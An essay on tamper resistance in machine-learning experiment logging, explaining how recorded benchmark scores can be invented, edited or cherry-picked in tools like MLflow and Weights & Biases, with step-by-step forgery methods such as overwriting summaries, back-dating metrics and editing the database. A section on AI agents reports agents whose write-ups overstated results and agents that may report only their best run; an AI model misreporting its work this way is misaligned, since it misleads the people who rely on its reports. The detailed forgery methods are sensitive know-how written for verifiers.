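# Trust assumptions and tamper resistance in machine learning experiment logging

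## Records of training runs and how they can be false

Experiment logging means recording each attempt to train or test a machine learning model. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model does well on example data. The outcome depends on many choices, including the data, the code, the size of each adjustment, and the random seed that fixes the order of the examples. A team may try hundreds of combinations, too many to remember, so researchers use tracking tools that store the details of each attempt and display them side by side. Two widely used tools are MLflow, which is open-source, and Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial product.

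A team uses the tracking tool as a laboratory notebook, and the records need little protection from tampering if the team has no reason to falsify them. But a paper's reviewer, a regulator, or a customer comparing models by their test scores may also want to know whether a published score is real, and the tracking record is a natural place to check.

The unit of such a record is the run, which is one execution of a training or evaluation program, together with its settings, code, data and results. MLflow defines runs as "executions of some piece of data science code", for instance one execution of a script called train.py. W&B's *Run*, a reference page for programmers, defines a run as "a unit of computation logged by W&B". But a W&B run begins when a script calls a particular function, and W&B marks it "finished" when the script exits without an error and all its data has reached the server,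 whether or not any training took place in between.

### What a tracking tool stores

The script first passes the tool its settings as a list of names and values, such as a learning rate of 0.0003 or a seed of 42. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, advises logging every value that changes a result, including the dataset version. In its example, the version is "v3", a text label that the researcher types in.

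Runs also record metrics, which measure how well the model is doing. Each metric has a name and a series of values, and each value has a time and a step, usually a count of how far training has progressed. W&B only allows steps to go up, while MLflow accepts steps that are out of order, have gaps, or are negative.

System readings show how heavily the machine was used. MLflow's *System Metrics* lists processor and memory use, network traffic, disk space, and the load and power draw of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the training. MLflow samples these every ten seconds by default. Software on the trainer's own machine takes the readings, and one setting turns them off. According to W&B's *Overview* of logging, W&B automatically collects similar readings and whatever the script prints to the screen.

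Logging tools don't always record which version of the code ran. Most teams keep code in Git, which gives each saved state of a project an identifier called a commit. MLflow records the commit when someone runs the code as a script or a packaged project, but not when the code runs in a notebook, the interactive format used for a lot of research. W&B's documentation is inconsistent about the default. The overview lists the commit among the things a user must switch on, while *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* describes it as automatic. Either way, W&B records the latest commit, which may not match the code that ran if the researcher had edited the code since that commit. W&B stores those edits in a separate file if code saving is switched on.

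Last come files, which both tools call artifacts: the trained weights, plots, sometimes data.

### From the script to the published table

Suppose a team tests a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of 200 questions with known answers, and the model gets 158 right. The evaluation script divides 158 by 200, gets 0.790, and calls the tool's logging function.

When a training script logs a metric with MLflow, the library inside the script sends a request to a server. *Log Metric*, from Databricks, which offers MLflow as a managed service, lists the request's contents as a run identifier, the metric's name and value, a time and a step. All of these come from the script's side, and the server records them without evaluating the model itself. It stores them in an ordinary database, which according to MLflow's *Backend Stores* is by default a single file called mlflow.db in the directory where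 the user started the program.

W&B first saves the data in a folder on the machine that runs the script, then copies it to a server. The delay can be long. For example, Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, tells users of clusters without outbound internet access to log offline and upload after the job ends. Until the upload, the only copy is on machines that the team uses.

When someone later reads the number back, a script may have logged the same metric several times. In that case MLflow returns the value with the latest time, or the largest if several share that time, as Databricks' *Get a run* explains. W&B shows the last value logged unless the user asks for something else, such as the best. MLflow's documentation also includes a query that returns the run with the best result in an experiment. Finally, someone copies 79.0% into a table in a paper or on a website. Nothing in these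 steps links the table cell to the database row.

A training record involves three roles. The trainer is the person, team or company that does the run and reports the result. The operator manages the server, database or cloud service that holds the record. The verifier is anyone who has to decide whether to believe the record.

The installation determines how separate the trainer and the operator are. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* describes two set-ups for people working alone, with everything on their own computer, so the trainer is also the operator. In its team set-up, a shared server holds the records, and the operator may well be the trainer's colleague or employer. W&B's cloud stores the records with an outside company, but W&B also sells to customers who keep them on a private server, so the operator is in-house. The verifier usually sees the least of the three. Even when a team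 makes a W&B project public, outsiders cannot see the commit or the command that started the run.

### Five ways for a score to be false

Now let the team publish 84.0% for the model that scored 79.0%. On 200 questions that is a difference of ten answers. The record behind the published score can be false in five ways:

1. The team invented the number. Nobody evaluated the model, and the script sent 0.840 to the server as a constant.
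2. Someone altered the entry after the run. The script logged 0.790, and a person able to write to the database changed it to 0.840.
3. The team left out unfavourable runs. It repeated the evaluation twenty times, with a little randomness in the model's answers each time, and kept only the run that reached 84.0%.
4. The run used other code or data than the team declared. The script skipped twelve questions that the model gets wrong, and 158 right answers out of 188 make 84.0%.
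5. The released model is not the one in the record. A larger model earned its 84.0% honestly, and the team released a compressed version that scores 79.0%.

A team can inflate a reported result by leaving out a fairly small number of runs, even if every number it keeps is correct. If each answer were an independent draw with a 79% chance of being right, about one run in twenty would reach 84.0% by luck, and a team that did twenty runs would have a better than even chance of getting at least one such score.

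Keita and Homan (2026) list similar attacks in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. They include invented numbers, edited logs, selective reporting and a more laborious form of invention, a fake training loop that keeps the hardware busy while printing results the author chose beforehand. They don't list undeclared code or data or a swapped model separately, but a customer would care about a swapped model as much as about anything else here, since the customer gets the released model.

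Only indirect figures exist for how often training records are false. Keita and Homan cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Daniele Fanelli, which pooled 18 surveys of scientists. About 2% admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, up to 33.7% admitted to other questionable practices, and about 14% said they had seen a colleague falsify data. These surveys are old and cover scientists in general, and people under-report their own misconduct, so they can't establish a rate for machine learning. They do suggest that dropped runs and convenient choices of data are a greater concern than outright invention. A record can also be false when the trainer is honest. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training, in 294 papers across 17 fields. Such a leak puts undeclared data into a run, possibly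 without the team knowing.

### Hashes and signatures

Most defences against these falsifications use two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file or message. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a hash of fixed length. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen hash, or to find two different inputs that give the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the single character 1 into a string of 64 characters that begins 6b86b273, and the character 2 into one that begins d4735e3a. Changing 79.0 to 84.0 in a long record changes its hash just as much.

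A verifier who noted a record's hash on Monday can tell on Friday whether the record has changed. A hash stored only in the same database as the record offers little protection, because whoever edits the record can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

A digital signature deals with that by adding a secret. The signer has a pair of keys, a private key that only the signer holds and a public key that anyone may have. The private key produces the signature, and the public key checks it. RSA, one of the methods in the standard, works even with tiny numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, let the private key be 7, and suppose that the record with 79.0% has the hash 4. To sign, raise 4 to the power 7 and keep the remainder after division by 33:

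4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The signature is 16. To check it, raise it to the public power 3:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

That matches the hash of the record. If someone had changed the record to 84.0%, its hash would be a different number, such as 5, and the check would fail. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use them to work out the private key, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

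Checking a digital signature does not establish who the signer is. NIST points out that anybody with a valid key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The verifier needs separate assurance that the public key belongs to the claimed signer, typically a certificate from an organisation both sides trust.

### Unaltered and true

A record is tamper-resistant if altering it is difficult, and tamper-evident if an alteration can be detected afterwards. NIST's glossary entry *Tamper resistant* similarly defines the first property as making alterations hard, expensive or both. A password on the database makes a record tamper-resistant by keeping most people out, but someone who gets past it may leave no trace. A hash held by the verifier makes the record tamper-evident, because it exposes changes even though it can't prevent them. Some systems, such as blockchains,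 have both properties. According to NIST's *blockchain* entry, the cryptographic links between blocks make the ledger tamper-evident, and older blocks become harder to modify as new ones are added. The more familiar word "integrity" can refer to either property, since NIST lists definitions of it both as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction" and as an ability to detect changes.

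Neither property makes a record true. If the script sends an invented 0.840 and the server immediately hashes and signs the entry, a verifier can confirm decades later that the entry is unchanged, even though it was false when it arrived. Hashes and signatures directly address the second falsification, the altered entry. They help against the others only when combined with something else, such as an observer of the run or hardware that signs a statement of which program it executed.

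Keita and Homan distinguish experiment nonrepudiation, a property they think is missing, from reproducibility, replicability and provenance. In their usage, a result is reproducible if someone else can rerun the experiment, and replicable if the rerun gives the same result. Provenance concerns where the data and code came from. Experiment nonrepudiation means that a tamper-evident record binds the reported numbers to one specific executed computation, and that the author cannot later alter or deny that record.

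A result can have some of these four properties without the others. Suppose the team publishes working code and the full benchmark, so that its result is reproducible. An outsider runs everything and gets 79.0%. The result has failed to replicate, but the team can answer that its own run scored 84.0%, which is possible because training involves randomness. Accurate records of where every file came from would not show whether this is true, because the team could still have invented the number. A record of the run's output, kept outside the team's control, would help. It might confirm the 84.0%, but that score would still be a lucky result that nobody should expect to see again.

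Keita and Homan borrow the term "non-repudiation" from security engineering, where it has a narrower meaning. Under NIST's definition, non-repudiation lets a third party verify that signed data came from the holder of a particular private key. A trainer who signs a false result of 84.0% with its own key satisfies that definition, since it cannot later deny having made the claim. Keita and Homan would reject this signature because they require that the author never hold the signing key and that the signature cover the code, settings and output of an actual run. They acknowledge that verifying the numbers does not fix a poorly controlled experiment.

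## Self-reporting: invented numbers and missing runs

Inventing the 84.0% score takes one line of code, because a tracking tool stores whatever number the script sends. The tool makers' own tutorials log invented numbers. The first example in W&B's *Quickstart* logs an accuracy of 0.9 and a loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of 0.1 as typed constants, below a comment marking where the training code would go. The next example makes up a whole run by drawing accuracies at random between about 0.70 and 1.00, and W&B charts them like any others. The *Quickstart Guide* for Trackio, a tracking tool from the AI company Hugging Face, also logs invented numbers, which it calls "fake training metrics".

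Invented numbers are a sensible way to teach a logging function. A general-purpose tool probably has to accept whatever values its users supply, since each team measures something different and the vendor can't do the measuring for them. But this makes the entries self-reported, because each number comes from the party whose work is in question and nobody else observed it.

When a script logs a score to MLflow, it can also send a "digest" of the dataset, a hash that should identify the exact test questions. According to Databricks, the script supplies this digest itself, and the logging request has no field for the data. A script that skipped twelve hard questions out of 200 can therefore still send the hash of the full set.

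### Readings that the tool takes by itself

The readings that a tool collects automatically still depend on the software or web address that supplies them, though they seem more trustworthy because the trainer doesn't type them in. MLflow gets its processor and GPU readings from Python packages that the user installs on the training machine, and stores them as ordinary metrics with "system/" in front of the name. W&B reads Nvidia GPUs with nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring program. It can also collect readings from web addresses that the user lists, a feature meant for monitoring large clusters, and whoever controls such an address controls the readings.

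Users can type in some of the entries that are normally recorded automatically. W&B's *Settings*, a reference page, lists settings for the Git commit attached to a run and for the type and number of GPUs. A value entered for the GPUs replaces the one that W&B detected. W&B classes the GPU settings as internal and doesn't support them as part of its public interface, but anyone can use them. W&B's *Environment variables* describes a setting for the machine name "you want to see in the wandb interface", and one that stops W&B from looking for a Git commit. A trainer may have an honest reason to use these settings, such as running a job in a container that has no Git folder or on a machine whose name means nothing to colleagues. A trainer who wanted to deceive would not need them, since the W&B library is open source and the trainer could edit it.

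Automatic capture mostly helps honest teams by recording what they might forget to log. For a suspicious verifier, a GPU reading is slightly better evidence than an accuracy figure entered by hand, because a careless forger may not think to fake the reading.

### What the author chose to show

Keita and Homan argue against treating tracking records in general as evidence. The author decides what to log, which runs to share and whether to edit the logs first, so a shared log reflects "what the author chose to show". They give W&B, MLflow and Neptune as examples, and add that these tools are valuable for a team's internal use.

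Keita and Homan illustrate the problem with two small tables of invented results, each giving the accuracy of four models at classifying the sentiment of a text. In the first table, a new method gets 94.7%, against 91.8% to 94.1% for three established models. In the second, the new method gets 91.3%, and the others get between 76.9% and 87.6%. Before disclosing that both tables are invented, Keita and Homan tell the reader that one comes from a real training run and the other from a language model, and ask the reader to pick the real one.

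Keita and Homan's trick is neat, but it isn't an experiment, because they had no participants and measured no error rate. An expert might also have doubted the second table, in which RoBERTa, an improved version of the BERT model, scores more than six points lower than BERT. The exercise does make it plausible that a well-chosen table carries no sign of where it came from, and I doubt many researchers would dispute this. The question is harder for logs, which can have thousands of entries that must all be consistent with each other.

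### How hard a detailed log is to fake

*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) argues that conferences should collect tracking logs with every paper that reports experiments, including the curves that show a model improving during training. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper and publish a rating. Most teams already keep such logs, and logs reveal much less than code. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, accepted anonymised W&B logs in 2026, but only as an optional attachment to a form about computing resources.

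Hicsonmez and colleagues expect their proposed rating to make fraud somewhat harder, and less forgivable once someone discovers it. They acknowledge that the rating would not certify that the outputs are authentic, and that the proposal is "not bullet-proof". Their statement that checking logs "ensures that reported numbers are backed by real training and evaluation traces" is therefore too strong.

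Some evidence from physics suggests that detailed records are hard to fake. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) used ChatGPT's data analysis tool to fabricate measurements of quantum devices. The tool produced four mutually consistent plots for a superconducting qubit and copied the noise of a common laboratory instrument. It also changed a real dataset, partly by adding a strip a few pixels wide, to make an unremarkable result look like a major discovery. But it could not keep a long series of measurements consistent, and it lost track of its own changes. Frolov and Kravchenko therefore recommend that researchers share large volumes of raw data.

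I don't think this carries over well to machine learning. A study of a quantum device can take months and leave thousands of files containing temperatures, magnetic fields and the traces of many human decisions, whereas a training log is often a few dozen noisy curves that a short program can generate. The tool also failed partly because of the limits of a chat window, which would not hinder a forger who writes a script.

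In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether three statistical detectors could tell forged training logs from honest ones. They trained small neural networks on three tasks and recorded 15 or 16 statistics at every step, such as the loss and the size of the adjustment to the weights. Their forger stopped training after 90%, 70% or 50% of the steps, then filled in the rest of the log by repeating the statistics from its last real pass through the data with a little noise added. Each detector was fitted to an honest run that the verifier had carried out. Given one forged log and one honest log, a detector rated the forged one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The main detector was much better at identifying runs trained on corrupted data on two of the three tasks, where it gave them a higher suspicion score than honest runs at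 least 98% of the time.

The largest of these networks had about 500,000 weights, and Nguyen and colleagues tried only one method of forgery. Their forger also did at least half of the training, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can invent a convincing log from nothing. But few cheats would need to invent a whole log. The team with the 79.0% model already has an honest run, with genuine curves and GPU readings, and only has to replace the result of the final evaluation. Adding five points to a benchmark score doesn't affect the processor temperature. If the log also contains test scores from earlier in training, the team can raise those too. Nguyen and colleagues concede that a log copied from a separate honest run passes their statistical check. They propose that the verifier recompute randomly chosen stretches of the training, which requires much more than a log.

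A detailed log makes a run harder to invent, but it adds only about as much work as obtaining a similar run to copy. The log does little to protect the one number most readers care about.

A second proposal by Hicsonmez and colleagues seems more useful to me for that number. Authors would submit the model's answers to the test questions and the script that scores them, and a reviewer would run the script. When five experienced reviewers tried this, a short script took them about five minutes and a long one up to an hour. In the running example, the reviewer would get a file with 200 answers and count the correct ones. This would expose a team that had quietly left out twelve questions or miscalculated the percentage. A team that knows the right answers could still correct ten wrong ones in the file, and Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that authors can forge the files.

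### Checklists and artifact evaluation

Conferences have relied mainly on two other safeguards, the first of which is the checklist. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors to confirm that they have disclosed their training details, error bars and computing resources. As Keita and Homan point out, an author who invented the results can tick every box. The same is true of REFORMS, a more thorough list of 32 items that 19 researchers agreed on. At NeurIPS 2024, researchers tested a language model that checked authors' answers against the text of their papers. Such a model can check whether a paper reports error bars, but not whether they came from real runs.

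Checklists are meant to prevent omissions, which were common. Keita and Homan cite a 2018 survey by Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo of 400 papers from two AI conferences. None documented everything another team would need to repeat the work, and a typical paper documented 20% to 30% of what was needed.

The second safeguard is artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check the code and data that authors submit with a paper. In 2023, Daniel Olszewski and colleagues reported on nearly 750 machine learning papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences. About 40% of the papers came with artifacts, and 44% of those ran, so roughly 18% of all the papers had working code. The conferences' artifact evaluation committees made no statistically significant difference to how many artifacts were available or worked.

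Newer figures do not show a clear improvement. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked for public code for papers accepted at five major machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. After several years of growth, the share of papers with code fell at all five conferences in 2025, and at two of them the decline had started in 2023. Overall, they found code for between 40% and 50% of papers, depending on the conference. These numbers measure something different from Olszewski's, because Hicsonmez and colleagues did not test whether the code ran.

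Even a perfect artifact would leave the main question open. The usual badges certify that code is complete and runs. The team with the 79.0% model could submit excellent code, earn a badge for it, and print 84.0% in the paper. A panel at a 2023 workshop on computer systems concluded that artifact evaluation should aim to make code reusable, and should not try to match exact numbers. (The Association for Computing Machinery, which defines the badges, does have a separate one for results that an outside team has reproduced.)

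Reproducing results provides better evidence, but it takes a lot of work and the outcome is often ambiguous. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe Edward Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5%, and the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped, so many of the failures probably came from poor descriptions rather than false results. Reviewers also have little time for such work. Liu and Sharma (2026) note in *Training Witnesses* that the ICLR conference alone received 60,000 submissions this year.

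### The best of several runs

The false entries discussed so far were invented numbers. A team can also leave out its disappointing runs, which makes the records incomplete even if every entry is genuine.

The size of the effect follows from simple statistics. Suppose that a model's score depends on the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the scores follow a bell curve. Write Φ(z) for the chance that one run scores less than z standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all of ten runs do so is Φ(z)¹⁰. For z = 1 this is 0.841¹⁰, or about 0.18, so the best of ten runs beats the mean by at least half a point 82% of the time. To get the expected score of the best run, weight each z by how likely it is to be the highest of the ten:

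E = ∫ z · 10 · φ(z) · Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The best of ten runs can thus be expected to beat the mean by 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.77 points.

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

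A lead of 0.77 points would be enough to publish in many subfields. In Keita and Homan's first invented table, which they designed to look ordinary, the new method leads by 0.6. If a team compares the best of ten runs of its method with a single run of an equally good rival, it will win ten times out of eleven, whatever the distribution of scores, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest.

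Small benchmarks make the problem worse. With only 200 questions, luck in the individual answers alone gives the score a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so twenty evaluations could turn 79.0% into 84.0% in the running example.

A team can get a fair estimate of its best model's performance if it trains ten models, chooses one by its score on a separate set of questions, and then runs that model once on the benchmark. The estimate is biased when the same questions are used both to choose the model and to report its score. Hicsonmez and colleagues list several versions of this: stopping training when the test score peaks, keeping the best saved copy of the weights from several attempts, and leaving out difficult test samples, which they say they have seen happen.

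The remedy is for the team to report how many runs it did, with their mean and spread, but the verifier has only the team's word for the number. A tracking tool doesn't help much, because the team can do a W&B run offline and never upload it, or choose the "disabled" mode, in which W&B records nothing. Keita and Homan's own tool, K-Veritas, counts only the runs that a team starts under its observation.

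### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Missing runs can distort a ranking even when an outside party does the measuring. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many unreleased variants of their models there, and that the scores of the variants they dropped never became public. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues also entered identical copies of one model under different names and got different scores, which shows that a company could benefit from entering more variants through luck alone. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

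LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected the accusation of unfairness. It answered that any company could submit variants for testing, and that each company chose how many to submit. It published scores only for models that a company had released, so that nobody could advertise the top score of an unreleased variant. It also objected that a simulation in the paper treated all the variants as equally good, when some are better than others and the purpose of testing is to find them.

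I think both sides are partly right. The winner among 27 variants owes its lead partly to quality and partly to luck. If all 27 were equally good, the luckiest would be expected to score about two standard deviations above the average. That advantage stays in the published score if the score reuses the votes that selected the winner, and it fades as new votes arrive after the release. LMArena's rule prevents one kind of model swap, but readers can't learn from it how many variants a company tried. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how much of the lead was luck.

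### Preregistration

Preregistration means stating the plan before seeing any results, which leaves a team less room to choose afterwards what to report. Medical researchers use it for clinical trials, and a NeurIPS 2020 workshop tried a version for machine learning in which reviewers judged the experimental plan before the authors had results. In the running example, the plan might be to evaluate the model on all 200 questions with five named seeds and report the mean. If the paper then reports the best seed, or only 188 questions, anyone who compares it with the plan will notice.

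Keita and Homan object that preregistration commits a team to a plan but doesn't tie the reported numbers to a run. A team that plans five runs can invent all five scores, do the experiment before registering the plan, or do the five runs four times and report the best set.

Researchers rarely know the right training procedure until they have tried several. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose letting them explore freely before they post a "blueprint" that fixes the data, model design and settings for one official run. A ledger, which Nguyen and colleagues have not yet built, would record every blueprint and the verdict on it, including rejected ones, so the number of official attempts would be public. The earlier exploration would stay unrecorded, so a team could still try twenty seeds and register the one that gave the best result. Having the verifier choose the seeds after the team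 registers its plan would prevent this.

### AI agents as authors of the record

AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly write both the log and the summary. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-invented one that they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

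This evidence covers only two models and one research problem, so it can't give a general rate of exaggeration. It does show that a researcher can now make a false report in good faith by passing on an agent's summary. Like a reviewer, the researcher has to check the agent's claims against its raw results. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity for AI systems that do research, includes a task in which an agent has to recommend whether to launch a new recommender system. The benchmark counts even silently omitting unfavourable measures, such as the rate of user complaints, as fabrication.

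Agents also make missing runs a bigger problem, because an agent can do a thousand runs where a student may get tired after ten. If the runs are equivalent and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the thousand can be expected to beat the mean by 1.6 points. The agent may report only that run, and the person who gave it the task may never learn about the other 999.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

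Regulators also depend on self-reported records. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, including the results, and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk also have to evaluate them, and they write the descriptions of those evaluations.

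For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires something closer to a tracking record. The technical documentation must include "test logs and all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. But only the provider knows how many tests it ran, so outsiders cannot confirm that the reports are complete. For most categories of high-risk system, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. The signatures show who vouches for a report and can be held responsible if it turns out to be false.

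The Act's main addition to self-reporting is the risk of getting caught. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for supplying incorrect or misleading information, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An inspector who ran the 200 questions on the released model would probably get a score near 79% and could ask where the 84.0% came from. Finding runs that the company never mentioned would be harder.

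## Mutability: what can be changed after a run, and by whom

A training record is mutable if people can change or delete it after the run. Verifiers usually read the record weeks or months later, so even if the script logged the true score of 0.790, somebody may have changed the entry since then. Tracking tools differ in which parts of a record they lock, but they leave much of it mutable because researchers need to correct labels, add forgotten metrics and delete failed attempts.

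### What MLflow locks

Programs change MLflow records through its API, a fixed set of requests that the server accepts. MLflow's *REST API* gives different rules for metrics, parameters and tags. Logging a metric again adds a second value and keeps the first. Parameters, which hold settings such as the learning rate, are permanent, and a request to change one produces an error. Tags are labels that users can overwrite or delete at any time, including after the run has finished. Databricks' *Log Batch* gives the same rules for the managed version of MLflow.

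Some tags contain important evidence. MLflow is retiring the field that holds the name of the person who did the run, in favor of a tag called mlflow.user. It also keeps the Git commit in a tag, so a team that ran undeclared code could later overwrite the commit with the declared one. Deleting a tag is also irreversible, according to MLflow.

A run's name, end time and status can also be changed. Databricks' *Update* lists five possible statuses, including "FAILED" and "FINISHED", and a single request can change a run from one to the other.

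A trainer can easily get around the lock on parameters by replacing the run. MLflow's Python library can create a run without executing any code and lets the caller choose its start time. According to MLflow's documentation, the Java library lets the caller choose the end time. To record a different learning rate, the trainer can create a second run, copy the metrics into it with their original times, enter the preferred rate, and delete the first run. The copy gets a new run identifier, so a verifier who had noted the original identifier would notice the switch.

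When a user deletes a run in MLflow, the server at first only marks it as "deleted", and ordinary searches skip it. If a team evaluated its model twenty times and deleted the nineteen worse runs, a verifier who searches with the default settings will find only the best one. Anyone checking for missing runs should therefore search for deleted runs too, which requires access to the server. Databricks offers one request that deletes up to 10,000 runs at once and another that restores them.

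Permanently removing a run takes a second step, the command `mlflow gc`, which erases runs already marked as deleted, together with their files. A Stack Overflow thread, *how do you permanently delete an experiment in mlflow*, quotes MLflow's description of the command, and MLflow's *Index* of commands still includes it in version 3.18.0. Once a run has been erased, a request to restore it fails with the same error as a request for a run that never existed, so a verifier can't tell from the error whether the run ever existed.

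### Two values for one metric

Metrics look safe under these rules, because MLflow never overwrites them. But a reader may still see the wrong value.

Suppose the evaluation script logs an accuracy of 0.790 at 10:00 on Monday. On Thursday, someone logs the accuracy of the same run again, this time as 0.840, and gives the time as 10:01 on Monday. The server accepts this because the client supplies the time. A reader can then ask for the score in two ways:

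| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Get run | 0.840 |
| Get metric history | 0.790 (Monday 10:00) and 0.840 (Monday 10:01) |

According to Databricks, the first request returns only the value with the latest timestamp. If two values share that timestamp, it returns the larger one, so a forger could use a tie to raise a reported accuracy but not to lower a reported loss.

The documentation for open-source MLflow is inconsistent about which value counts as the latest. The REST page gives the same rule as Databricks, but the pages for the Python and Java libraries describe the most recently logged value at the largest step, so time only breaks ties. If the script logged 0.790 at step 5,000 and the later entry of 0.840 had no step, which MLflow treats as step zero, a reader would get 0.840 under the first rule and 0.790 under the second. The server probably uses the second, since both libraries'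 pages describe it. The developers also recently adopted the same order for a related search, according to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes*, a copy of the notes for version 3.18.0. A forger could get 0.840 returned under either rule by logging it at step 5,000 with a later time.

A verifier should therefore ask for the full history. If it shows two values for one metric, the verifier can ask the team why. Two values don't prove fraud, since the team may have found a bug in the scoring script and evaluated the model again. The history is weaker evidence of when the second value arrived, because its only timestamps are those the client sent.

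### What Weights & Biases and Trackio leave open

Weights & Biases (W&B) keeps two versions of each metric. The history has every value the script logged, step by step. The summary has a single value, by default the last one, and appears on the run's overview page. A user can change the summary after the run has finished, and W&B warns that the previous value is then lost.

Weights & Biases lets users edit a finished run's config, which holds the settings that MLflow calls parameters and locks. The company describes how to change the config, display name, tags and notes "without re-running the experiment", and how to edit many runs with a short loop.

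The history is harder to alter. W&B documents several ways to read it but no way to edit or delete a single row. Users can resume an old run and add rows at the end. Adding rows in the middle seems to be difficult, because W&B only lets steps go up. In the forum post *New metrics for old epochs*, a user who had recomputed metrics from old saved weights asks how to make them appear at the correct steps. W&B has also offered a preview feature called "rewind", which returns a run to an earlier step and lets it continue differently from there. W&B archives the original history.

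In the running example, the trainer opens the finished run with a short script, sets the accuracy in the summary to 0.840, and saves. The overview page now shows 0.840, but the history still has 0.790. The two can differ innocently, since a team can tell W&B to use the best, highest or average value as the summary. But 0.840 appears nowhere in the history, so it can't be the best or highest value.

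This check fails if the score was never in the history. W&B lets users write a value directly into the summary, even after the run has ended. This is a natural way to store the result of a final evaluation, which produces a single number, so the published score may well be the least protected one.

W&B users can also delete whole runs. Deleting a run keeps its artifacts by default, so a verifier may find saved weights that belong to no visible run.

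Trackio offers less protection than either. Hugging Face's *Storage Schema and Direct Queries* explains that Trackio stores each project in a single database file, by default on the user's machine, with the metrics as plain text. Trackio's query command can only read the file, but many free programs can edit it because it is in SQLite format. Trackio also stores a SHA-256 hash for each version of an artifact, but the hash is in the same file as the record, so it offers little protection.

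Users of Trackio can delete a run or move it to another project. Hugging Face's *Python API for Managing Runs* suggests moving old runs to a project called "archive" to keep things tidy. A moved run disappears from the first project. If the team moved its nineteen worse evaluations and then shared the first project, a reviewer would see one run and no sign of the others.

### Direct edits to the database

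MLflow's restrictions on changing a run apply only to people who go through its server, so someone who can log in to the underlying database can bypass them.

The database keeps all metric values in one table and the latest ones in another. *How Do You "Permanently" Delete An Experiment In Mlflow?*, a copy of an old forum answer, gives commands for deleting rows from both. An operator with the same kind of access can also change 0.790 to 0.840 in both tables and leave the time and step alone. "Get run" then returns 0.840, and the history returns only 0.840, with Monday's original time. A verifier could compare the two values left by the Thursday entry in the earlier example, but after this edit the record has only one value.

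Traces of the old score may survive elsewhere. A backup from Monday night would still have it, and so would the script's screen output, if anyone kept it. If the team saved the model's 200 answers, that file still has 158 correct ones until somebody edits it too. But the operator often controls all of these. A researcher who works alone with MLflow's default settings needs no special access to edit the database file.

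### Who can make the changes

The table shows what each party could do to the honest entry of 0.790, though the details depend on the team's permission settings.

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Run owner | Log a second value in MLflow, change the summary in W&B, or delete the run |
| Team administrator | Usually the same for colleagues' runs, and decide who else may do it |
| Operator of the team's own server | Edit the database, its backups and the server's own logs |
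| Hosting company | The same, for every customer |
| Intruder | Whatever the stolen password or software flaw allows |
| AI agent with write access | Whatever its account allows, for thousands of runs in a short time |

A run's owner wants a good score and has the easiest access to the records. A hosting company can alter records without its customers being able to see that it did, but it would gain little from changing one customer's reported accuracy and would risk losing other customers. A verifier should normally worry more about the owner, or about an operator who works for the same employer.

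#### Intruders

Security researchers found two serious flaws in MLflow's access controls in 2026. *CVE-2026-2652 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the first. In MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier, a server could leave some web addresses open even with authentication switched on, because of a mismatch between two software frameworks that MLflow uses to handle web requests. Outsiders without credentials could submit and cancel jobs, read job results, and insert invented trace data into experiments. A trace records the steps an AI application took to answer a request, such as the prompts and tools it used. Version 3.10.0 fixed the flaw.

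The entry mentions traces and jobs but not metrics, so this flaw may not have let an outsider change the 0.790 figure directly. It is a greater problem for evaluations of AI agents, where the trace is often the main evidence of what the agent did.

The second flaw could do more damage. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2635 mlflow* (2026), a settings file in MLflow contained a default username and password that an attacker could use to run any program with the administrator's powers. Anyone who could reach the server could do this if the operator had never changed the default.

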